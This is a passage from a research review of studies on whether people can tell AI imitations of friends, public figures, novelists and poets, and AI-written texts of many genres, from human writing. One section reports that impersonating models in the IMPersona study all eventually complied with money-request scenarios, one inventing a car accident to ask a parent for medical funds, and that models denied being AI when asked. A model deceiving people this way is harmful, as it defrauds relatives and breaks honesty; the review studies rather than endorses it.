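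### The same replies, judged by friends and strangers

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed the same replies to people who knew the imitated person and people who didn't. That person, a volunteer, gave the researchers 72,652 private messages from about ten years. The researchers used the messages to build five imitators on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B: one with fine-tuning, two with forms of retrieval, and two with both fine-tuning and retrieval.

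The test had 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. For each question, judges saw the volunteer's own answer shuffled among the imitations and ranked all the answers by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

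The friends ranked the volunteer's own answers first most often, significantly above those of the best imitator, which combined fine-tuning with retrieval (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred an imitator to the real person, and this difference was also significant (p = 0.00000005). Their favourite used retrieval without fine-tuning, which the friends found least convincing.

Asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big cities and gave a short reason. The reply from the imitator that the strangers liked also leaned towards big cities, but added a line about sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. Chat models often give this kind of balanced answer. A stranger with a short profile can judge little more than whether a reply is sensible, and a fuller reply may well seem more sensible. A friend can compare the reply with years of the volunteer's actual messages.

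Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, and retrieval helped most with opinions. Friends preferred the imitator that used both over retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and over fine-tuning alone in 61%.

The tiny p-values call for caution because they treat every ranking as independent evidence, although the rankings came from only 12 people and concerned a single volunteer. These five strangers consistently preferred the machine, but other strangers might not, and another volunteer might be easier to recognise. The contrast between the groups is still informative because friends and strangers read the same replies, so a difference in the texts can't explain why they disagreed.

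An earlier test suggests that friends rely heavily on style. In *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024), acquaintances of each participant saw ten pairs of answers, one from the participant and one from a model. The researchers had edited the answers to remove differences in syntax, so that judges would concentrate on the ideas. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that in a test of this kind models fooled acquaintances 48.3% of the time. Since chance is 50%, the acquaintances showed no overall ability to recognise the person. This is a stronger result than the 2025 paper's own interpretation, which is that acquaintances couldn't tell the difference in half the cases.

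### Three minutes with a friend

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-party test in which judges chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The test involved 12 imitated people, 114 judges and more than 1,000 conversations.

Three of the models were large commercial ones, given a sample of 15 to 38 of the person's chat messages in their prompts. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, on different amounts of the person's message history. Most of the imitators also had a "memory", a form of retrieval that used summaries of the person's past. The d′ values below use the real person's pass rate of 71% as the human baseline.

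| Imitator | Pass rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 1.21 |
| Llama fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% | 1.20 |
| Llama fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% | 0.92 |
| Llama fine-tuned on the full history, no memory | 42% | 0.74 |
| Llama fine-tuned on the full history, with memory | 44% | 0.68 |
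| The real person | 71% | – |

The prompted models tended to sound too polished and too enthusiastic. Llama matched the best of them when fine-tuned on 500 examples and did clearly better when fine-tuned on the full history, for less than $5 in computing. Some of Llama's advantage may come from having more of the person's writing rather than from fine-tuning itself, because it was trained on hundreds or thousands of the person's messages, while the prompted models were given a few dozen at most.

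The best imitator's d′ was 0.68, slightly lower than the 0.87 for "Human or Not", where players tried to spot bots among strangers. The imitation was about as hard to detect even though the judges in this study knew the person being imitated. They also mistook the real person for an AI in 29% of chats.

Shi and colleagues asked judges how close they were to the imitated person, how often they texted that person, how much they used AI and whether they had played similar games. Only texting frequency and experience with AI predicted how accurately they judged. Friends and siblings who rarely texted the person had trouble recognising them, perhaps because they didn't know how the person types.

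Some conversations began with a general question, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a question about a favourite holiday. Both the real person and the best AI imitator seemed more human on personal topics. On a seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed, the real person's average rose from 4.39 on general topics to 5.05 on personal ones, and the imitator's rose from 3.19 to 4.17. There is no sign that personal topics made the two easier to tell apart.

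Whether the memory helped is less clear. On personal topics, the fully trained Llama scored 4.17 with it and 3.50 without. On general topics, the version with memory scored slightly lower, perhaps because it sometimes inserted remembered details where they didn't belong. Each version had around 100 chats, so both differences and the two-point difference in overall pass rate could be due to chance. The evidence that more training data helps is stronger, since the pass rate rose at each step from 500 examples to the full history.

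Judges identified the models most reliably by asking about current events, such as a recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about the person's surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work, because the models stayed in character. A model with web search could now answer the halftime question, but it would still need information about its supposed surroundings at the time of the conversation.

Shi and colleagues also gave the models scenarios that involved using the impersonation to ask for money, and all the models eventually complied. In one example, a system based on Claude made up a car accident and asked a parent for help with more than $2,000 in medical bills. The scenarios tested whether the models would make such requests, not how many parents would pay.

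### Friends as rival imitators

Researchers can also compare a model's imitation of a person with a friend's. Wellyanto and colleagues developed the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with the real person and an impersonator in the same room for up to ten minutes, then decides which is real. All three know one another.

The study started with ten groups of three friends, who took turns in each role. Judges identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%). Those who were wrong were, on average, 72% confident in their answers.

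The rules removed much of the advantage that people might have from knowing each other well. Players discussed an assigned problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could forfeit the prize for asking unrelated personal questions. This kept judges from identifying someone by asking what the judge had given them for their birthday. It also made the game mostly a test of style and personality. In interviews afterwards, players mentioned word choice, typing habits, and signs of how organised or outgoing someone was.

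The AI system imitated the lead author and ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with no fine-tuning. Its prompt included a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography, and it could retrieve passages from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about a decade. Each prompt contained around 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of old messages, far more of the person's writing than the prompted models in *IMPersona* received.

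Twenty of the author's friends took part, without knowing that one player was an AI. In one round, the AI and a friend both pretended to be the author, and the judge had to decide which was really him. In a later round, the AI played against the author himself. The last column of the table shows how far from 50% each result had to be to count as statistically significant.

| Contest | Result | 95% interval | Needed for significance |
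|---|---|---|---|
| Real person against a friend | Judges identified the real person in 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 21 of 30 |
| AI against a friend | Judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 9 of 10 |
| Author against the AI | Judges identified the author in 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 15 of 20 |

None of these results is distinguishable from guessing. Ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time, and 20 tosses split 13–7 or more unevenly about 26% of the time.

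This result doesn't show that the AI was as convincing as the author. His friends' true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 82%, which would make the AI a poor imitator, or as low as 43%, which would make it more convincing than he was. If their true accuracy were 65%, a study would need around 90 rounds to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

The results conflict on whether the AI was better than a human impersonator. The AI won seven of its ten contests against the author's friends. But it fooled judges in 7 of 20 rounds against the author (35%), while human impersonators in the first study fooled judges in 13 of 30 (43%). The two studies had different players, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

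The final round had problems beyond its size. The author was typing in two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each one. The judges had also already played a round with the AI.

Several judges thought the AI overdid the author's style by using too many emojis, repeating the same greeting, and opening a conversation with a catchphrase he usually saved for the end. Dragon's designers had similarly found that a little slang worked better than a lot. Shared history also came up despite the rules. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference.

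These studies also imitated very few people, a weakness that more rounds would not fix. Guo and colleagues imitated one volunteer, and Shi and colleagues imitated twelve people. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated only their lead author, who also built the system and recruited his own friends as judges. If he is unusually easy or hard to imitate, even a thousand judgements about him would be poor evidence about anyone else. The studies show that a model can fool some people when it imitates a friend of theirs, but they are too small to estimate how often this would happen in general. All three also used models that are small or out of date by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

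### A philosopher and a panel of politicians

Public figures are easier to study because much of what they have said is already available. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Judges had to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

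The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time. The 98 ordinary participants, who were asked to find the human philosopher's answer, averaged 1.2 correct answers out of five, or 24%.

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the experts' score of 51% with five options corresponds to about 77% with two options. The blog readers' score corresponds to about 75% and the ordinary participants' to about 55%. The experts could clearly tell Dennett from the model to some extent, but they would still be wrong about nearly one pair in four. This supports the conclusion in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), which summarises the experiment, that people can no longer identify a model's text beyond doubt.

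The ordinary participants resemble the strangers in Guo's test, since they could judge only whether an answer sounded like a philosopher's. But the experts scored only three points higher than the blog readers, a gap too small to be meaningful with just 25 experts. General knowledge of philosophy may have been almost as useful as detailed knowledge of Dennett. For two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The model had four attempts at each question, which gave it several chances to produce an answer that sounded more like him than his real one.

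In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) imitated many more people with much less information about each. They took 520 answers by 112 panellists, about half of them politicians, from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions in the role of each panellist, given only the first paragraph of their Wikipedia article as background. A representative sample of 948 British adults, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated how likely it was that the named speaker had given each answer.

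Judges found the model's answers more authentic than the real ones. The effect size was 0.55 when judges saw a single answer, but 0.28 when they compared the real and imitated answers side by side. On this scale, 0 means there is no difference and 1 means every difference goes the same way.

In another part of the study, the researchers attached some real answers to the wrong speaker, and judges rated these as less authentic, so they weren't simply accepting everything. These judges also saw the speaker's biography and still slightly preferred the imitation (0.25). But the biography could hardly help them catch a mistake, because it was the same Wikipedia paragraph that the model had received.

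Judges who said they were familiar with the speaker gave much the same pattern of ratings, though there were too few of them for the differences to be significant. Even these judges probably knew a politician's party and reputation better than how the politician would phrase an answer. The model used phrases such as "I think" far less often than the panellists and reused many more words from the question, but judges didn't seem to mind.

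The real answers were also at a disadvantage because the study compared transcripts of the panellists speaking live on television with tidy written answers of about 200 words. Herbold and colleagues suggest that the pressure of a live broadcast made the real answers less coherent. The model might have less of an advantage over the same politicians' newspaper columns.

An imitation could seem authentic and still misrepresent the speaker. Judges thought about half of the imitations differed in content from the real answer. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that 13 took a different position, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. How closely an imitation matched the content of the real answer was not notably related to how authentic it seemed. Given a few lines of biography, a model could produce something a politician might plausibly say, but it could not reliably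 predict the politician's actual answer.

### Novelists under prompting and fine-tuning

The best evidence on style alone comes from imitations of novelists. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 expert writers competed with AI models at imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking an MFA, the standard American graduate degree in creative writing. Each passage was at most 450 words, and the instructions described its content in detail, so neither the writers nor the models needed to know the author's opinions or work out what would happen next.

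At first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as the human writers, which was 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and the content of the new passage. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would imitate. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the AI and human passages without knowing which were which, and the writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage over the human one.

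| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

When the AI was only prompted, experts judged the human imitations closer to the author's style, while general readers were evenly split. After the model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI on both questions.

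Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look more dramatic. Experts judging style chose the AI about three times as often as the human, but the odds ratio is 8.16. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human. With only two options, those odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI. The table's shares for prompted AI come from the paper's odds ratios by the same calculation.

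*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a sequel that describes the same contest, also gives figures that look stronger than those in the table. It reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Each case is the majority verdict of three experts, which exaggerates any preference. If each of three independent readers has a 73% chance of choosing the human passage, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

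The human passages came from writers imitating the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they couldn't use the author's own passage because judges might remember it or find it online. As in the AI's seven wins out of ten against the lead author's friends, the model was the better imitator but wasn't compared with the real person. The fine-tuned model also had much more material to learn from. It had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had received 20 passages. When both had the same material, experts preferred the humans.

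The judges chose the better passage or, when shown the author's original, the one closer in style. They weren't trying to detect AI. The original let even general readers check the author's style directly, while friends in the other studies had to rely on memory.

Fine-tuning seems to work partly by removing traits typical of chatbot writing. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When the models were only prompted, expert readers were less likely to choose passages with high detector scores. Stylistic features, mainly clichés, explained about 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of what put experts off is still unidentified.

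For 29 of the 30 authors, readers judged the fine-tuned model closer in style than the human writers more than half the time, so the result doesn't depend on one or two novelists who are easy to imitate. The amount an author had published made no difference, although more data clearly helped in *IMPersona*. Even the least prolific of these novelists may have written enough for a model to learn their style. The median cost of training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words was $81.

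## Written text, genre by genre

The models that imitated novelists best had been trained on an author's complete works. Most people who use a model to write only give it a headline, an essay question or the name of a hotel and accept the result. Most studies of finished text test this kind of writing.

Accuracy in these studies ranges from below 50% to 100%. Genre explains less of this range than one might expect. An encyclopedia entry might be easier to fake than a news report, but results within the same genre sometimes differ by 40 percentage points or more.

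### Two studies of many genres

For *TURING*, Kalashnikova and colleagues collected 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. The 214 participants made 9,164 judgements, of which 7,943 passed quality checks, about 16 for each text. Participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". They did better with factual and tightly structured formats than with more complex genres, and some models were easier to spot than others. Two automated detectors reached 88% on the same texts, so the machine-written texts did differ from the human ones in ways that most readers missed or misread.

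Wang and colleagues started from existing collections of human writing in nine languages, such as BBC news in Hindi, crime reports from a local paper in Modena, and answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They had models write counterparts, often from a title alone. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but its models date from 2024, and GPT-4o wrote more of the texts than any other model. After the first round of judging, the annotators listed the features that had revealed the AI texts and wrote new prompts to correct them. They then judged new texts from most of the collections.

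| Texts | Accuracy with original prompts | With revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialect tweets (single texts) | 50% | – |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 51% | 47% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 80% | – |
| Russian academic summaries (single texts) | 80% | 69% |
| Vietnamese news summaries | 80% | 63% |
| Arabic article summaries | 82% | 63% |
| Hindi news | 85% | 66% |
| Japanese news | 86% | 86% |
| Arabic news from *Youm7* | 93% | 52% |
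| Italian news (three models) | 88–100% | 81–85% |
| Chinese student essays | 97–98% | – |
| Chinese government reports (triplets) | 97% | – |
| Chinese questions and answers | 98–100% | 94% |
| English reviews of research papers | 100% | – |
| Arabic news from the SANAD collection | 100% | 66% |
| Russian news | 100% | 87% |

The Japanese figure is doubtful because the paper gives 86% for the original prompts in its tables but 62% in its appendix. The overall average of 87.6% is consistent only with 62%.

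In the 13 settings that annotators judged twice, average accuracy fell from about 88% to 72.5% when the AI was given better instructions. That is very roughly a fall in d′ from 1.7 to 0.85, so the new instructions removed about half the difference that specialists could perceive. They were mostly to include names, numbers and other specifics, and to avoid bullet points and Markdown, the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for formatting.

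Accuracy fell most for *Youm7*, an Egyptian newspaper, dropping from 93% to 52% with a new prompt. In the first round, the annotator's main clue was that each human article was one unbroken block of text, while GPT-4o divided its articles into short sections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting and converting the human texts may have produced the solid blocks. If so, the annotator was partly detecting how the researchers had prepared their data. The clue would be useless on a newspaper's website, where every article has the same layout.

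Other habits were harder to remove. An annotator checked 200 new reviews of research papers and found that the revised prompt had fully closed the gap in only two. The new SANAD prompt asked for phone numbers where necessary, and GPT-4o supplied fake ones such as 123456789.

### Why the two studies disagree

Pairs are easier to judge than single texts, but by the calculation at the start of this report, that explains only about four points of the 29-point gap between the studies. Only two of Wang's settings showed single texts. Annotators judged about 58% of those texts correctly, close to *TURING*'s 59%, but the match is probably a coincidence, because three-quarters of the texts were Arabic tweets that one student judged.

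Prompts could explain much more. Wang's revised prompts lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so if the texts in *TURING* came from prompts of similar quality, over half of the remaining 25 points would disappear.

Practice is another possible explanation. *TURING*'s participants made about 43 judgements each, spread over ten genres, and improved by a negligible 0.1–0.2% as they went along. Many of Wang's annotators read hundreds of texts from a single source. The Italian annotator was confident after two or three examples, because the larger models always put the title between double asterisks and mentioned the city first. After revised prompts removed these habits, the annotator noticed others: stock opening sentences after 10 to 20 articles, a shortage of passive verbs after about 100, and each model's general style after more than 200. Four or five texts in a genre are too few to learn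 these other habits. In ten of Wang's 21 settings, annotators also saw labelled examples beforehand. They averaged 95% accuracy in those settings and a little over 80% in the others, though the genres and languages also differed.

Finally, Wang's annotators were specialists in language technology. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five experts were highly accurate on articles, while non-experts performed at about chance. A difference that large could explain the whole gap between the two studies, even if prompts and practice had no effect.

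The two studies can't show how much each of these causes contributed. Sixteen of Wang's 21 settings had only one annotator, so when the genre changed, the annotator usually changed too, and often the language and prompt as well. The 51% for Vietnamese Wikipedia is one undergraduate's score. Researchers could learn more by having *TURING*'s participants judge some of Wang's pairs and Wang's annotators judge some of *TURING*'s texts.

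### Poems by famous poets

Poetry has produced some of the most widely reported failures to recognise AI text. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes their method and disputes what the result means. Porter and Machery used only the prompt "Write a short poem in the style of" the poet, and kept the first five poems for each, regardless of quality. Each participant read five real poems and five imitations of one named poet, all fairly short, and said which were which.

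*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions about AI authorship in Amazon reviews, found that readers were right 46.6% of the time. If they had no bias towards either answer, that is a d′ of about −0.17. Readers noticed some difference but got the labels backwards, as judges did with GPT-4.5 in live chat, though the effect here was much smaller.

Yet the poems were easy to tell apart. Nearly all of ChatGPT's had a regular metre, and most were in four-line stanzas with a simple rhyme scheme. Davis proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly classifies 88% of both the human and the machine poems, a d′ of about 2.3. Davis wrote it after reading the poems, which gives it an advantage on them, but it also classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology as human.

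Readers seem to have taken difficulty as a sign that a machine wrote a poem. They wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery think people also liked ChatGPT's poems better because they were easier to understand. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* adds that rhyme, which anyone can recognise, may have helped ChatGPT.

The choice of poets matters because, although they were among the most skilled writers in any of these studies, their poems were unlike what a casual reader expects a person to write. Four of Chaucer's five were in Middle English. Two-thirds of participants were not at all familiar with their assigned poet, and 90% read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis suggests that poets with more popular appeal, such as Kipling or Dorothy Parker, might have had a better reception.

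The experiment is also weak evidence that ChatGPT could imitate anyone. Apart from the Shakespeare sonnets, Davis finds no resemblance between ChatGPT's poems and the poets' styles. One imitation of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and one of Dickinson began with a whole stanza she wrote. Knowing which poet they were supposed to be reading can't have helped people who didn't know the poet's work, much as a short profile did little to help the strangers in Guo's test.

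A strong model doesn't seem to be necessary, either. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, mention a 2021 study in which readers generally failed to distinguish human poems from those of GPT-2, a far weaker model. The result probably reflects readers' difficulty in judging poetry more than the model's skill.

Béchard, a novelist who studied GPT-4's poetry at Harvard, found that people more often took its poems for human when the prompt imposed more constraints. Expert readers may be much harder to fool, but the evidence is thin. In a case study by Holyoak (2026), two expert poets both identified the AI poem, but two people would both be right one time in four by guessing.

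### Reddit threads and online reviews

Online discussion is a more ordinary kind of human writing. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a real Reddit post followed by two comment threads side by side. One was the actual discussion from December 2023. The other had the same structure and usernames, but GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had replaced every comment with one of about the same length. The human comments were those Reddit displays first, based partly on votes, so they were typical of what users see but probably better received than the average comment.

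Bouleimen and colleagues prompted the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas or examples. The 203 participants, tested in May 2025, picked the human thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o (d′ of about 0.6) and 56% against Llama (about 0.2). The researchers compare the 39% error rate with the supposed 30% pass mark for the Turing test. This is misleading because guessing would produce a 50% error rate, so participants did see a difference, though only a small one in Llama's case.

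In an earlier experiment, Park and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the human comments and compared them with GPT-3's. Participants recognised the AI conversations 59% of the time. The result was almost the same even though the model was much older and the human writers were only pretending to be forum users. The effects of these two differences may have cancelled out.

Other studies of social media disagree widely. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 203 people on both social media comments and news, with GPT-3.5 as the model. By Wang's summary, they were right 78% of the time with the comments and 57% with the news. Wang's own annotators did better with news, where they were mostly 80–100% accurate, than with Arabic tweets, where they were 50% accurate. The prompt for the AI tweets asked for a random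 tweet in a given dialect. The student who judged the tweets flagged about 37% of GPT-4o's and 36% of the human ones as AI, and so could hardly tell them apart.

For reviews, the largest sample comes from a public quiz run by linguists at Lancaster University. Each player judges 15 positive hotel reviews from a bank of 400. Some prompts for the AI reviews asked only for a positive review, others asked for specific details, and the most elaborate also asked for typing errors. Bot or Not?'s *Text editions* (2026) reports an average score of 64.8% from 7,066 responses by July 2026, with no separate score for each kind of prompt. In February, before the *Guardian* published a feature that linked to the quiz, the average was 60.7% from 589 responses. By subtraction, the players who came later averaged about 65%, roughly four points higher than the earlier players on the same kind of text. All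 the players chose to take part, so they may be better at the task than the public as a whole.

People have done worse with restaurant reviews. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, April 2026) includes two studies of them. In one, 151 consumers were right 53% of the time, and in the other, 80 people were right in about half of 800 judgements.

### Student essays

Ramos also includes a study by Šindlerová and colleagues, in which 60 trainee teachers judged student essays meant to resemble the work of 17-year-olds. The trainees were right 49.9% of the time. Wang's annotators were right 97–98% of the time with Chinese student essays, although the two sets of essays seem to belong to the same genre.

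Wang used two sets of human essays. The first had 600 essays of varying quality by pupils in grades 7 to 12, and the machine essays compared with them answered different questions. The second had 51 high-quality essays, and the machine essays answered the same questions. Accuracy was almost the same with both sets, so neither the pupils' skill nor the mismatch of topics seems to have mattered much. But with accuracy this close to 100%, a modest effect would be hard to see.

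The annotators could easily recognise text from the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Chinese model ChatGLM-4-9B. It often began with the word "title", moved from "first" to "finally" in a predictable order, and stayed neutral or cheerful where real teenagers wrote about anger, confusion and sadness. Models that imitate a 17-year-old may avoid some of these signs, as models with a persona did in live chat. But the trainee teachers were also less familiar with AI text than Wang's specialists, so the persona can't explain all of the difference in results.

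University lecturers fell in between. Fiedler and Döpke asked 63 of them to judge passages that resembled German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI passages and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

Essays contain evidence that readers could use to tell AI text from human text. Kendro and colleagues gave one exam question to 240 people and to four versions of ChatGPT, from 3.5 to 4.5, and asked for at least 250 words. The ChatGPT essays had a significantly more varied vocabulary. They were also much longer, so a reader who knew this could have identified many of them by length alone. Among the human writers, neither education, from high school to doctorate, nor being a native speaker made a significant difference to vocabulary. Replacing school leavers with doctorate holders would therefore not bring the human essays closer to ChatGPT's on this measure.

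### Applications, manuscripts and clinical advice

In professional writing, as in student essays, the writer usually wants to sound competent and polite, which is how chatbots sound by default. Most studies of professional writing in Ramos's review report accuracy near chance, but results for personal statements range from near chance to almost perfect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 17 admissions committee members were right 56% of the time about statements for medical school. Eight spine surgeons and trainees could not distinguish applicants' fellowship statements from ChatGPT's. But two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified the AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

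The human writers in these studies were mostly applicants rather than professional authors, and evaluators often thought the AI documents were better. Ramos argues that institutions should therefore stop rewarding polished prose in applications, since applicants could always pay someone to polish it.

In studies of clinical advice, the human writers are experts in the subject. Franke Föyen and colleagues asked 45 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to judge answers to mental health questions that people had sent to a newspaper. The clinicians couldn't tell whether an expert or an AI had written the advice. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* tested shorter texts written for people trying to lose weight. Participants judged 62.5% of the human messages to be human-written, but also half of the AI messages. These AI messages were a second batch,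 which participants rated as more helpful than the first.

Even a full research paper may be too short for readers to tell whether AI wrote it. Jain gave 20 experienced surgeons manuscripts of about 2,500 words, some of them written by ChatGPT-4, and the surgeons judged correctly whether a manuscript was AI-written 54% of the time.

### How common near-chance results are

Ramos found 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could. For text, only two of the 24 accuracy estimates were significantly above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers who correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a story 66% of the time. The other came from a live conversation in which participants knew that their partner might be a chatbot.

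The count of two in 24 exaggerates how often people fail. To calculate the margins of error, Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, as if each had made a single guess. The median text study had 21 judges, and seven of the 21 studies had fewer than ten. By this method, accuracy must exceed 71% to be significant with 21 judges, and even a perfect score isn't significant with two. The physical therapy study had two raters, so its interval runs from about 33% to 100%, although they must have judged dozens of statements to score 97% and 99%. Those scores are strong evidence that these two raters could spot AI statements, but only weak evidence that other people could.

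Ramos also searched a single database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records. Many of the text studies came from medical journals, where researchers often test a handful of colleagues.

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers, combined 15 results on text and found an average accuracy of 52%. Its searches ended in October 2024, so it covers older models. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 66%, which includes a d′ of zero and the scores from *TURING*, the Reddit experiment and the hotel quiz. The average fits the title, but the data do not rule out a moderate ability to detect AI text. A single average is also of limited use because the studies are, according to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), "incomparable in almost every aspect".

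### What makes a genre easy or hard

People's accuracy on student essays can be 50% or 98%, so genre predicts accuracy poorly. Some features of the writing seem to matter more.

AI text is harder to tell from human text when human writers follow fixed conventions. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of Wikipedia, and the introduction to a Wikipedia article leaves a human editor little room for individuality. The Vietnamese test also matched the length of each original, and the annotator did no better than guessing. Likewise, 128 medical students and doctors failed to distinguish GPT-4o's multiple-choice exam questions from human ones. By contrast, human summaries of research paper reviews vary in length and structure, while the models' summaries had headings such as "Strengths" and "Weaknesses", and Wang's annotator was almost never wrong.

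Conventions also help only if the model can follow them and write accurately about the subject. In Kazakh, GPT-4o kept ending sentences with the same phrase. When the topic was Stephen King's *It*, the model attributed the novel to a prominent Kazakh author.

Concrete detail can expose a model that was not given the facts. A journalist knows who was arrested, on which street and what the police said. A model given only the headline has to stay vague or make something up, and Wang's annotators noticed missing names, dates and sources in several languages. Invented details are harder to catch in hotel reviews, where few readers could check whether the shower was cold, and in personal profiles, for which *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites accuracy of 50–52%. Access to facts may help explain why *TURING*'s participants found factual formats easier to judge while Wang's annotators had trouble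 with Wikipedia, since models can more easily write about facts they learned in training.

Longer texts give readers more evidence, but they probably help only readers who know what to look for and are willing to keep looking. Short length may explain why readers had trouble with Arabic tweets. Participants in the Reddit experiment did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but with 16 they were close to guessing, perhaps because they stopped reading carefully. There was no significant overall trend. Jain's surgeons had far more text and still did badly.

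The human writers' skill has no simple effect either. Poems by great poets seemed less human than ChatGPT's to people who rarely read poetry, while journalists' command of detail made their work easy to recognise. As in live chat, the result may depend on how closely the human text matches the reader's idea of human writing, rather than on how good it is. None of these studies tested this directly by changing only the human writers. A poetry experiment could easily do so by adding amateur poems to those by Plath and Eliot.

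Newer and larger models are not always harder to spot. The same Italian annotator identified 88% of articles by Anita (a small model that specialises in Italian), 99.7% of those by the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and 100% of those by GPT-4o. Reddit readers also found GPT-4o easier to recognise than Llama 3 70B. In Kendro's essays, the two newest models had the least human-like vocabulary. A capable model can be recognisable when nobody tells it how to write, as GPT-4.5 was without its persona. But most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for those of late 2026.

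## Who is judging

Wang's specialists noticed habits in AI text that most readers miss, but hardly any of the studies above gave the same texts to different kinds of readers. A few experiments do this, or train some judges and not others. Their results differ on how much familiarity with language models helps, partly because familiarity can mean anything from occasional chats with one to editing its prose for a living.

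### Five readers who were rarely wrong

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote a counterpart to each article from its title, subtitle, approximate length and publication. The articles averaged just over 700 words. Annotators read them one at a time, without the titles, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explained every decision.

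Five people judged the first 60 articles. Four of them never used language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. On average, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with a similar background. Together, the five experts flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. They went on to read four more sets of 60, with no feedback on their answers.

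| Author of the AI articles | AI articles flagged (average expert) | AI articles flagged (lowest of the five) | Human articles flagged (average expert) | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 3% | 0 of 60 |
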